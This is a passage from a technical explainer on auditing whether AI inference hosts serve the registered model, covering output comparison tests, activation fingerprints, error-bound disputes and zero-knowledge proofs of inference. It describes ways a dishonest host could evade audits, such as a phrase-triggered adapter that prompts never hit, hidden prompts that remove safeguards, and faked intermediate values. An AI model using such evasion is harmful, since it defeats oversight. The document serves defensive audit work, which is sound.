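| blue | 5.00 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| grey | 4.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 5.18 |
| green | 3.00 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 3.40 |

The auditor would pick "blue". An honest host whose chips round differently might score "blue" 4.98 and "grey" 4.61. Its totals are then 5.18 and 5.19, so it writes "grey". The auditor looks up "grey" in its own table and records the gap between the two totals there, 5.20 − 5.18 = 0.02. A host running another model might score "blue" 4.30, "grey" 4.00 and "green" 4.40. Its totals are then 4.50, 4.58 and 4.80, so it writes "green", and the auditor records a gap of 1.80. If either host had written "blue", the auditor would have recorded a gap of 0, regardless of the model used.

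The auditor next caps the gaps, because sampling cutoffs may rule out the host's token and make its gap infinite, and a few huge values would dominate the average. One workable cap is the 99.9th percentile of gaps in honest runs. The auditor then averages the capped gaps over many tokens and flags the host if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers with the right model on trusted machines and scores them the same way. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap before capping rounded to 0.00 in honest runs, compared with 0.04 with 4-bit weights and 0.51 with the wrong seed.

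### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, which is a few paragraphs of text. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest sample scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If honest samples score 1, 2 and 3 and dishonest samples score 2.5 and 4, the dishonest sample scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

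A test with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms for an auditor to accept. The paper therefore also gives a stricter AUC, which counts only thresholds at which fewer than 1% of honest samples raise an alarm. On that measure, the 300-token result drops from 0.9993 to 0.977, which means catching about 95% of the quantized samples. With 100 tokens, the figure is 0.79, or about 59% caught. The table gives the stricter measure for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested.

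| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method needs so many tokens because most of them match even when the host uses a different model or seed. According to the paper, over 98% of tokens match exactly when the host is honest. But the 4-bit models also matched on 92 to 93% of tokens, and a wrong seed still matched on 76 to 85%, because at most positions one token is much more likely than the others.

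The shared seed makes the method hard to fool. A simpler test ignores the seed and measures how surprising the host's tokens are to the registered model on average. With 4-bit weights, Qwen3-8B had an average surprise of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the original. Lowering the 4-bit model's temperature to 0.89 reduced its average surprise to 0.37, which would look normal on such a test, but slightly raised its average Token-DiFR gap, from 0.05 to 0.06.

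At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise, so an auditor can check a public service without a shared seed. But a dishonest host could use the right model only for those requests. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method on speculative decoding. They expect it to work if the host records how it chose each token, for instance whether it accepted the small model's proposal or rejected it and drew again.

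### When the chips differ

For the two smaller models, changing the GPU or the serving software made almost no difference. Results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, changed much more. When the auditor used an H200 and an honest host used an A100, 97% of tokens matched. The average gap was 0.02, the same as for a host on an H200 with an 8-bit attention cache. Running the right model in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM reduced the match rate to 95% and raised the average gap to 0.06, above the 0.05 gap for 4-bit weights.

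Capping fixes part of this, because the honest host's average came from fewer but larger gaps. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights even with all these set-ups in the honest pool. But it could no longer detect the small change in temperature once the pool included A100s, and adding the Hugging Face runs made the 8-bit cache hard to detect too. When both sides used the same chip and software, it detected all of these faults within a few thousand tokens.

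An auditor therefore loses sensitivity with each additional set-up it accepts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main analysis because the differences were as large as those from an 8-bit cache, and they say users have to decide whether to accept such differences. As a shortcut, they suggest picking one reference set-up, deliberately applying a change that everyone can tolerate, and treating any larger difference than that change produces as a fault.

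### Fingerprints of intermediate values

A wrong model that happens to pick the right token leaves no trace in the text, but it does leave one in the model's intermediate values, or activations. Activation-DiFR compares those. At each position, a current model produces a list of 4,096 or more activations, a. Sending all of them would take too much bandwidth, so the host multiplies a by a random matrix P and sends only the short result,

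f = Pa,

which might contain 8 numbers. The auditor uses the same matrix on its own activations and measures the distance between the two short lists. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so close activations give close fingerprints.

Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 on the stricter measure. Detecting an 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens. The host and auditor need to share the seed that generates P, but not a sampling seed. This method also requires the host to send more data when the two sides use different chips. To detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, the host had to send 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, and 7.25 bytes when the host used an A100.

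Like the hashes of intermediate values that Cankaya suggests storing, a matching fingerprint shows that the registered checkpoint could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a host trying to save money would gain nothing by running another model's text through the checkpoint, because it has to run the full model anyway. But the checkpoint can read a finished text faster than it can generate one, so a host with a very cheap substitute could still save some money. And a host that wants to insert propaganda or faulty code into its answers isn't trying to save money. Checking the tokens with Token-DiFR as well would catch most of these substitutions, since text from elsewhere would rarely follow the shared noise.

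### Error limits for each operation

A threshold drawn from honest runs depends on which runs the auditor happened to include. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, calculate how far rounding could push each operation in a model. (This is a different Yao from the inventor of the millionaires' protocol.) For a sum of n numbers, the computed total can miss the true one by at most

γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u),

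and u is the largest relative error from one rounding. With three significant digits, u is 0.005. Adding 1000, 4 and 4 takes two additions, so γ is about 0.0101 and the limit is about 10.2. The true total is 1008, so the two honest answers from the earlier example, 1000 and 1010, both pass.

This limit assumes that every rounding error pushes the result in the same direction. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and replacing γ with about 4u√(n − 1) gives a limit that holds with at least 99.93% probability. For 10,000 additions, this limit is 25 times tighter. For operations with several steps, the program calculates how much the earlier errors can grow at each step and adds the new rounding error. Softmax, for example, turns scores into probabilities by subtracting the largest score from the others, taking exponentials, summing them and dividing. The program doesn't carry the limits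 from one operation to the next, because after dozens of layers they would be too loose to exclude anything.

Even for single operations, the calculated limits are loose. Yao and colleagues also ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded the largest differences for each operation, and tripled them to set measured limits. The measured differences were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated limits. The team then tried to change a model's output by slightly altering its intermediate values while staying within the limits. Under the worst-case limits, up to 12.6% of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded, depending on the target token. Up to 2.4% succeeded under the tighter probabilistic limits, and none succeeded under the measured limits. The measured limits also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of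 up to about 0.3%.

TAO uses both kinds of limit to settle disputes. The host commits to its answer, and anyone may rerun the model and object. The two sides then divide the computation into parts, find the first part whose results differ by more than the measured limits, and divide that part again until one operation remains. Splitting a model with 1,000 operations into ten parts at a time takes three rounds. If the host's result for that operation is outside the calculated limit, the host loses. Otherwise, a group of independent machines repeats the operation and votes on whether the host's result is within the measured limits. TAO added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, but it used 32-bit arithmetic. As with AFTUNE, a dishonest host could alter results more without being caught at the lower precision that large services generally use.

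### Tests that see only the answers

An outsider usually can't see the seed, activations or logs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that uses only the model's answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, then checks whether answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source.

For one-word answers, resemblance can simply mean being identical. Suppose the trusted model says "yes" 80% of the time and the service says it 60% of the time. Two answers from the trusted model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the service agree with probability 0.52, and one from each agree with probability 0.56. The distance between the models is

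0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

The distance between the output distributions of two identical models would be 0, but the distance measured from samples also reflects chance. To account for this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two models' groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the original ones.

For longer answers, the test counts the positions where two texts have the same token or character. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost under $1. However, counting matching positions can miss differences in how words are combined. If one model answers "yes, safe" and "no, unsafe" equally often, and another answers "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally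 often, each word is equally common at each position. The distance between the models is then 0, even though they never give the same answer.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the trusted model, then scores all 101 by how far down that model's list of likely tokens their tokens tend to be. If the service's answer scores above 30 of the 100, its rank is 0.30. If the service runs the trusted model, its ranks over many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1, while another model's ranks tend to bunch together. Each query looks like an ordinary user's, so a host can't easily spot the test and switch models.

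The rank test detected hidden prompts that removed a model's safeguards, but it missed small changes. Zhu and colleagues averaged the chance of detection as the share of substituted answers went from none to all. They call this average an AUC, but it isn't comparable with the AUC for Token-DiFR. It was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it was 0.049, no better than the 5% rate at which the test flags honest services by chance.

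*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of queries needed to check an image classifier. It generates pictures close to the border between two categories, where a small change to the model is most likely to change the label. Fewer than ten such queries detected every modification tested. An input of 2.02 separated the two toy models for the same reason. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shortens the answers instead. It compares single-token replies, which works because models asked for something random differ in which answers they give most often.

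### False alarms

Tests that compare only answers often flag a different model when an honest host has just made different implementation choices. In one of the comparisons by Zhu and colleagues, the test from *Model Equality Testing* flagged a Mistral service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space cut the flag rate to 21%. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, two had high scores partly because they used an older prompt format.

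In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare which tools models choose instead of what they write. They offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and record its choice 50 times for each of 20 tasks. They use the same distance as in the yes-or-no example, but with tools in place of words. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 models. Adding a system prompt to an unchanged model caused a false alarm in 1 of 15 trials, compared with 10 for *Model Equality Testing* and 8 for the rank test. A system prompt of a single space made *Model Equality Testing* reject three of five models.

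Fifteen trials on five small models are not many, and the method's tolerance can let a partial model substitution pass. AgentProv accepted a host that answered half the requests with GPT-4o-mini and half with the real GPT-4o. The test is also designed to ignore a new system prompt, which an auditor concerned about hidden instructions would want to know about.

*API-TAIL* allows for honest variation more directly. It first finds the temperature at which the service's answers, taken together, look most typical of the claimed model. This absorbs changes that affect every answer. It then counts the individual answers that still look very unlikely and compares the count with results from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. False alarms stayed at or below 6.9% for all 26 ordinary honest services in the study. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers substituted, the chance of detection ranged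 from 33% to 100% for the main substitutes. The two older tests, once recalibrated to tolerate the same configurations, detected none. In ordinary use, API-TAIL also largely missed one substitute, the previous release of the same Qwen model served from its developer's own platform. It did not detect this substitute at 10% substitution and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

An honest host that faces a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A second test with new prompts will usually clear a host that failed by chance. It won't clear an honest host whose prompt format differs, because that difference will show up again. An auditor should look for the cause of a failure before accusing anyone of swapping the model.

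### Failing to find a difference

Passing one of these tests doesn't prove that a host is running the registered model. Most of the tests assume that the models match and raise an alarm only if the data contradict this, so a weak test or a small sample makes it easier for a cheating host to pass. A pass is stronger evidence of honesty when cheating hosts rarely pass. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 77.4% chance of detection, an honest host passes 95% of the time and a cheating host 22.6% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the host is honest by about four. With the rank test on the 8-bit Gemma model, honest and cheating hosts pass about equally often, so a pass provides almost no evidence of honesty.

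Equivalence tests reverse the burden of proof. They were developed largely to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one. As Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, explain, the tester fixes a tolerated distance θ in advance and starts by assuming that the true distance D is at least that large:

- Starting assumption: D ≥ θ
- Conclusion if the data contradict it: D < θ

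Suppose the registered model refuses 80% of a set of dangerous requests, and the auditor will tolerate a difference of 5 percentage points. The service refuses 80 of 100 such requests. An ordinary test finds no difference, but it would also have found none with 74 refusals. In the simplest equivalence test, the auditor must rule out both a rate below 75% and a rate above 85%. With 100 requests, the plausible range for the service's rate is about 73% to 87%, so the auditor can't declare the models equivalent. If the service refuses 800 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 78% to 82%, and the auditor can. Under an equivalence test, a host that supplies too little data fails instead of passing, and an honest host no longer fails for a trivial difference when the sample is very large, as it eventually would in an ordinary test.

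Liu and Gandy construct equivalence tests for the kind of distance that *Model Equality Testing* and AgentProv use. One version uses a standard approximation and can produce too many false findings of equivalence when the tolerance θ is small. Another resamples the data, which controls that error better but makes the test less likely to detect true equivalence. Liu and Gandy also suggest setting θ to the smallest distance the test could reliably detect. That would be a poor rule for a safety audit, because the tolerance would depend on how much data the auditor had collected rather than on how much harm a difference could do. An auditor could also run Token-DiFR as an equivalence test by requiring evidence that the average gap is below an agreed limit.

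### Differences that appear only rarely

Any test based on averages can miss a model that behaves differently only in special cases. Suppose a service matches the registered model on 99% of requests but outputs "yes" 20% of the time instead of 80% on the other 1%. Its overall rate of "yes" is 79.4%. Its distance from the registered model is 0.000072, about a thousandth of the distance in the earlier example, so it would pass under almost any tolerance.

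Looking at the largest gaps instead of the average helps detect rare faults if they turn up in the sample. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that, for 1% of tokens, picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. The average gap did not reveal the fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from several kinds of machine. Setting all but the largest 0.01% of gaps to zero before averaging detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

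No way of combining the scores will help if none of the tested prompts triggers the changed behaviour. For example, a host could load an adapter that changes the model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and an auditor writing test prompts will almost certainly never include that phrase. Replaying logged requests from real users is better, because the log includes the phrase if anyone has used it, but a random sample of those requests is as likely to miss a rare phrase as it is to miss a rare substitution.

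### Who needs the weights, and what the host reveals

The more sensitive methods require someone with a copy of the registered checkpoint, while the others require only sample answers from a source the auditor trusts.

| Method | What the host supplies | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | answers, seed and sampling rules | weights |
| Activation-DiFR | answers and fingerprints | weights |
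| TAO | answers, and intermediate values in a dispute | weights and architecture |
| Rank test | answers | weights |
| API-TAIL | answers | weights |
| Model Equality Testing | answers | answers from a trusted copy |
| AgentProv | tool choices | tool choices from a trusted copy |

If the developer keeps the weights secret, an auditor can still use the last two. The auditor could save answers to some harmless prompts during the audit and later compare them with the public service's answers. For a reseller of a closed model, the developer's official service can provide the trusted answers. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models this way and told all of them apart, but they caution that the result is strong evidence and "not a complete identity certificate".

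An auditor with the weights learns little from fingerprints that it couldn't calculate from the text, but an outsider could learn more. One fingerprint of 8 numbers isn't enough to work out 4,096 activations. However, if the host fingerprints the same position in the same text with 512 different random matrices, an outsider who knows the matrices has 4,096 equations and can usually solve for every activation. The host should therefore encrypt its fingerprints for the auditor and refuse to process the same text repeatedly with new matrices. The two sides could also compare fingerprints with the secure distance test described earlier for weights. This would take very little computation because the test would compare 8 numbers per token instead of a trillion weights, though the auditor would still need the checkpoint to compute its own fingerprint.

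## Proving that an output came from a committed checkpoint

The output checks that detect small changes need an auditor who holds the weights, and attestation needs a chip maker that everyone trusts. A zero-knowledge proof of inference needs neither. (Inference means running a trained model to get an answer.) It works in three steps:

1. At the audit, the developer publishes a commitment C to the weights, and the registry records it.
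2. In service, the developer attaches a proof to an answer, showing that the weights inside C, run on the user's prompt, give exactly that answer.
3. Anyone who has C, the prompt and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

Because the audit and the service refer to the same commitment C, nobody has to run a separate equality test, and input substitution fails. Suppose the registry holds C, a commitment to the toy model with w = 0.5, but the host serves w = 0.49. For an input of 2.02, the host's model answers "no" and the registered one answers "yes". The host can't open C to 0.49, so it can't prove "no". For an input of 3, both models answer "yes", and the host can prove that answer only by doing the calculation with 0.5. A valid proof therefore shows that the user has the registered checkpoint's answer, but it doesn't show what else the host ran.

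Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents a working prototype called FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that FlashProve would help outside evaluators as well as users.

### A layer as an equation

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer first scales and rounds the weights, much as in quantization. The proof system then does all its arithmetic in a finite field, here the integers modulo a prime p, as in the socialist millionaires' protocol.

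Take p = 101 and a layer with four weights. It multiplies the inputs 4 and 6 by each row of weights and adds:

2 · 4 + 1 · 6 = 14

3 · 4 + 5 · 6 = 42

The host has to prove that both equations hold for the committed weights.

A host could exploit dropped remainders to claim a false result. Models often scale a result down after a multiplication, for example by dividing by 10 and dropping the remainder, which turns 42 into 4 because 42 = 10 · 4 + 2. But 42 and 143 are equal modulo 101, and 143 = 10 · 14 + 3, so a host could claim that the result was 14. To prevent this, the proof must also show that the quotient and the remainder both lie between 0 and 9. Then 10 times the quotient plus the remainder is at most 99, so it can't reach 101 and wrap around.

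*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) applies such limits to every step of a full-sized language model. Its prime is about 2.1 billion, so each number fits in one 32-bit computer word, which makes the arithmetic fast. But a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 540 million, and some other steps come closer to the prime. Two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, used primes of more than 250 bits, which leave room for any value a model produces but make the arithmetic slower.

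### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

A checker could confirm the two equations by repeating them, but it doesn't have the weights, and for a real model that would mean running the model again. The sumcheck protocol replaces all the multiplications with a test at one random point. For the four-weight layer it goes as follows:

1. The checker picks a random number, r = 7, and uses it to blend the two rows into one, multiplying the first by 1 − r = −6 and the second by 7. The claimed outputs blend into −6 · 14 + 7 · 42 = 210, which leaves 8. The weights blend into 9 and 29, which only the host knows. The claim is now that 9 · 4 + 29 · 6 leaves 8.
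2. The host draws a straight line through the two blended weights, 9 + 20t, and another through the two inputs, 4 + 2t. It multiplies them and sends the result, g(t) = 36 + 98t + 40t². At t = 0 this equals the first product in the sum, and at t = 1 it equals the second. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) leaves 8.
3. The checker picks another random number, t = 4, and computes g(4) = 1068, which leaves 58.
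4. The checker works out the input line at 4, which is 12. The host opens the commitment at the point (7, 4) and shows that the weight line there is 89. The checker confirms that 89 · 12 also leaves 58.

The 89 is a mixture of all four weights, 18 · 2 − 24 · 1 − 21 · 3 + 28 · 5. An ordinary hash commitment can't be opened to a mixture like this, so the host needs a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the value of any such mixture without handing over all the weights.

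Now suppose the host has changed the last weight from 5 to 6. Its outputs are 14 and 48, which blend into 50. The polynomial from its own weights, 36 + 126t + 54t², passes the second step because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 50. But at t = 4 it leaves 91, while the committed weights still give 58.

To pass the second step with false outputs, the host must send a polynomial that differs from the true one, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. False outputs can also combine to give the right value for one choice of r, so the host's chance of avoiding detection is at most 3 in 101. Real systems choose from far more numbers. Sable draws its random numbers from a set of about 2^124, and Solberg calculates an overall error of 2^−103.

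With longer rows, the host and checker repeat the middle steps, and each round halves the number of products left to check. A row of 4,096 weights takes 12 rounds. In the middle of a model, the checker doesn't know the inputs either, so it can't work out the value 12 in the example above. It treats that value as a claim about the previous layer's output and tests the claim in the same way, working back layer by layer to the prompt. As in the Schnorr proofs, a hash can supply the random numbers, so the host can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

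### Lookup tables for everything else

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications. Models also compute exponentials, round numbers, and replace negative numbers with zero, and none of these operations is a simple polynomial. For each one, the host and checker agree on a public table that lists every permitted input with its output, and the host proves that each pair it used is in the table.

A method called LogUp does this with fractions. It first merges each pair into a single number. If the model used the entries 5, 5 and 9, then for any z,

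1/(z − 5) + 1/(z − 5) + 1/(z − 9) = 2/(z − 5) + 1/(z − 9).

The left side comes from the model's steps, and the right side comes from the table and the host's count of how often it used each entry. The checker tests the equation at a random z. If the host had used 6, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(z − 6) and the right side would have no matching term.

In a finite field, though, adding the same fraction p times gives zero, so a host that used a false entry exactly p times would pass. A run of Sable on 16,384 tokens has enough lookups for this to happen, since it involves about 700 billion, hundreds of times Sable's prime p. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of about a billion and has the prover keep a separate count for each group.

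### Proving the audit as well

All this ties answers to C, but the auditor still has to know that C contains the model it tested. An auditor with the weights can recompute the commitment. For one without them, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose that the developer prove the test result too:

1. The auditor chooses a measure and a passing range. The measure could be how much probability the model gives to a refusal when it receives a dangerous request.
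2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights give the score it reports.

The developer commits to the weights before seeing the texts, because it could otherwise train the model to do well on them. It computes this commitment once and reuses it for later audits. In principle, proofs about users' answers could also refer to it.

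Auditors want to keep their test texts secret, but this design reveals the texts to the developer, so the auditor has to write new ones for the next model. The design also produces a single number calculated by a formula, which suits a multiple-choice exam better than a week of experts trying to get the model to misbehave. Luck and colleagues showed that certifying a model on a fixed test set need not predict how it behaves elsewhere.

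### From days to minutes

For years, proofs of this kind were too slow for language models. In 2024, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* demonstrated them on simple statistical models, image networks and small transformers (the type of network behind language models). ZKAudit, an audit system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built the same year, also proved how the developer had trained the model. In January 2025, *TopLoc* estimated that, with the proof systems of the time, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove (roughly 17 minutes per token) and about 18 days to check.

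The estimate counts the work for each token separately, whereas Sable's proofs cover all the tokens of a finished answer in a single pass over the text. The other savings came from smaller primes, better use of GPUs and lookup methods that need fewer commitments.

The table shows proving times for several systems. The first three come from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), and the others from the work already described. The hardware differs from row to row.

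| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million weights | 3,652 s | yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion | 803 s | yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 s | yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | four models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 s, covered operators only | yes, in the full protocol |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 s, covered operators only | yes, in the full protocol |
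| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens | yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | no |

The zkLLMPoT times are for 512-token texts and cover only the main operations of a transformer, so a complete proof could take longer. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

FlashProve's 9 seconds is an average. According to Solberg, it works on batches of 24, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. Maverick is a mixture of experts that uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, which makes proving much faster. Pogorelec reports that a proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model on a standard server, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

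Proving an output with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in its own serving program, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. A 16,384-token sequence takes 398 seconds, because the work in the attention step grows with the square of the length. The proofs are 106 to 477 mebibytes, much larger than FlashProve's, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core.

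A Sable proof covers every token of an answer, the stopping rule, and random sampling from a seed that the host didn't choose. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely one after a given text. FlashProve also has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored answer but accepts some tokens that weren't the most likely choice. This mode doesn't check random sampling, and it would pass an answer that the host had cut short.

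Proving takes so much compute that no large service will prove every answer, but an audit needs proofs only for a random sample, as with recomputation, if the host has already committed to its log. A 99% chance of catching substitution in 1% of answers requires a sample of 459. At FlashProve's average speed, one GPU would take about 71 minutes to prove that many answers of 1,024 tokens each. The auditor must choose the sample, because a host that chose it would leave out the false answers.

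### Why Sable suits open weights

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and the four-weight example shows what leaks. The host sent 36 + 98t + 40t². The checker knows that the first input was 4, so it can divide 36 by 4 and learn that the first blended weight is 9. Every proof reveals a few equations like this, and enough equations determine the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs are enough, which a service proving a million answers a day would produce in under half an hour.

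None of this matters for a model anyone can download, because Sable's commitment to the weights is a plain Merkle root that a user can recompute from the public checkpoint or get from a registry that has done so. The user can then check a vendor's answer without owning a GPU or storing the model. This would have helped customers of the companies hosting Kimi K2, though those companies would have had to switch to Sable's arithmetic.

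To hide closed weights, the host has to mask what it sends. In the example, it could first commit to a random polynomial, such as 20 + 3t + 50t², and state that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 93. The checker picks a random multiplier, 3, and the two sides run the test on the original polynomial plus three times the random one:

96 + 6t + 89t².

Its values at 0 and 1 now add up to 8 + 3 · 93, which leaves 85, as they should. But the checker sees 96 where it used to see 36, and it can't recover the 9 because it doesn't know the random polynomial. The final value, 89, also mixes weights, so the host has to add random numbers to the committed data as well. Solberg describes each of these measures, and random salt in the hash tree, as standard. Combining them with a prover that handles the model piece by piece would still need its own security analysis.

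FlashProve already hides the weights, but each commitment can be used for only about 16 million requests. Every proof opens a few positions of the committed data, and the random numbers that protect those positions eventually run out. A developer who proved a million answers a day would need a new commitment after about 16 days, and making one takes about 39 minutes.

The developer would then have to show that the new commitment contains the audited weights, which again requires an equality proof for two commitments. In principle, the developer can open both at the same random point and prove in zero knowledge that the results agree. In the example, both would give 89 at (7, 4). If the last weight had changed from 5 to 6, the new commitment would give 117, which is 16 modulo 101.

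Most of these newer proofs rely on hashes instead of discrete logarithms, so Shor's algorithm, which breaks the socialist millionaires' protocol, doesn't break them.

### The arithmetic gap

Commercial services run models in floating point, where the rounding depends on the chip and the batch. If the host serves a floating-point model but generates the proof for an integer version, the proof describes a different computation from the one that produced the output.

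FlashProve's integer model chose a different most likely token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token answer would match completely less than once in a thousand times, even at the lower rate, so the host could prove almost none of its honest answers of that length. Song points out that outsiders can also learn something about the model's hidden values from each failure, because whether the host can produce a proof depends on those values.

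The direct remedy is to serve the integer model, as Sable requires. A fixed program converts the 16-bit checkpoint to integer form, and Solberg's serving program then computes the converted model's output bit for bit. With one user at a time, the serving program produced 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for an ordinary 8-bit version. With 32 simultaneous requests, it ran at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed and took 39 seconds to produce the first token, compared with 15 for the 8-bit version.

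The integer model is also a little worse. The table compares it with the 16-bit original and an ordinary 8-bit copy on a general-knowledge exam (MMLU) and a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Model | Format | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | ordinary 8-bit | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Sable's integers | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | 79.6% | 92.7% |
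| Qwen3-30B-A3B | ordinary 8-bit | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sable's integers | 78.0% | 91.4% |

A loss of one or two points may be acceptable, but the behaviour changed as well. On the mathematics problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. A safety audit of the 16-bit model would miss this sort of shift, although this particular one isn't dangerous. As with other quantized copies, both the audit and the commitment should cover the version in service.

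An integer version of a model matches the floating-point original more closely when it uses more bits. The program in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* stores each weight with about 19 bits of precision. On a small Qwen model, its most likely token was the same as the floating-point version's at 509 of 512 positions. It doesn't produce proofs, though, and extra precision makes a proof longer. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits instead of 8 in one part of the attention step would recover about a third of the accuracy that Qwen2.5-32B loses, but would lengthen the proof by 30 to 68%.

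### Proving a sample of the work

Song's design lets the service keep running in floating point. The host commits to its real weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The serving program records the values that pass between the model's operations as it answers. Afterwards, the host proves that a random sample of those operations was correct to within a rounding allowance. Each check starts from the operation's recorded inputs, so small errors don't build up from one layer to the next. In tests on five models, about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of work all fell within the allowances.

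The number of samples depends on how much cheating the checker will tolerate. If half of the work is wrong, one random check misses it half the time, and 105 checks all miss it with a probability of 2^−105. This many checks are needed because a hash picks the samples, so a dishonest host could change some random padding and try again until the sample avoided the bad work. Even after 2^64 attempts, its chance of success would be about 2^−41. Song's design checks three kinds of work this way, for a total of 315 samples. If an outside source supplies the randomness after the host has committed, retrying is harder and 153 samples are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

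With the default settings, a host could get just under half of the work wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. The method can therefore catch a host that swaps in a cheap model, which gets nearly everything wrong, but it isn't guaranteed to catch one that changes a few words. For a model with only 0.6 billion weights, proving an answer took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating it, so Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers. The fastest version still lacks a full proof that it reveals nothing.

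A client who accepts a weaker guarantee can use checks that take much less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the host commits to every intermediate value in a Merkle tree. The client then picks a few random paths from the answer back to the prompt, and the host opens only the values along them. In the two-neuron model from earlier, an input of 2 gives 2 and 0 at the neurons and 6 at the output. The client might check that 3 · 2 + 0.5 · 0 = 6 and then that the first neuron's 2 follows from the input.

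A path through a real model covers a tiny part of it, so checking one would usually miss a single false value. The method relies instead on the statistical tendency of models that behave differently to have different internal values nearly everywhere. Anchuri and colleagues found this tendency in an image classifier and in Llama-2-7B, and all their attempts to fake the values failed. This is weaker than a mathematical guarantee, since someone may find a better way to fake the values, but the method cuts the host's work from minutes to milliseconds.

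This method doesn't necessarily require public weights, but the client needs a neuron's incoming weights to check it directly. Unless the host proves each neuron's computation in zero knowledge, it has to reveal some weights with every path, and repeated checks would expose more of the model.

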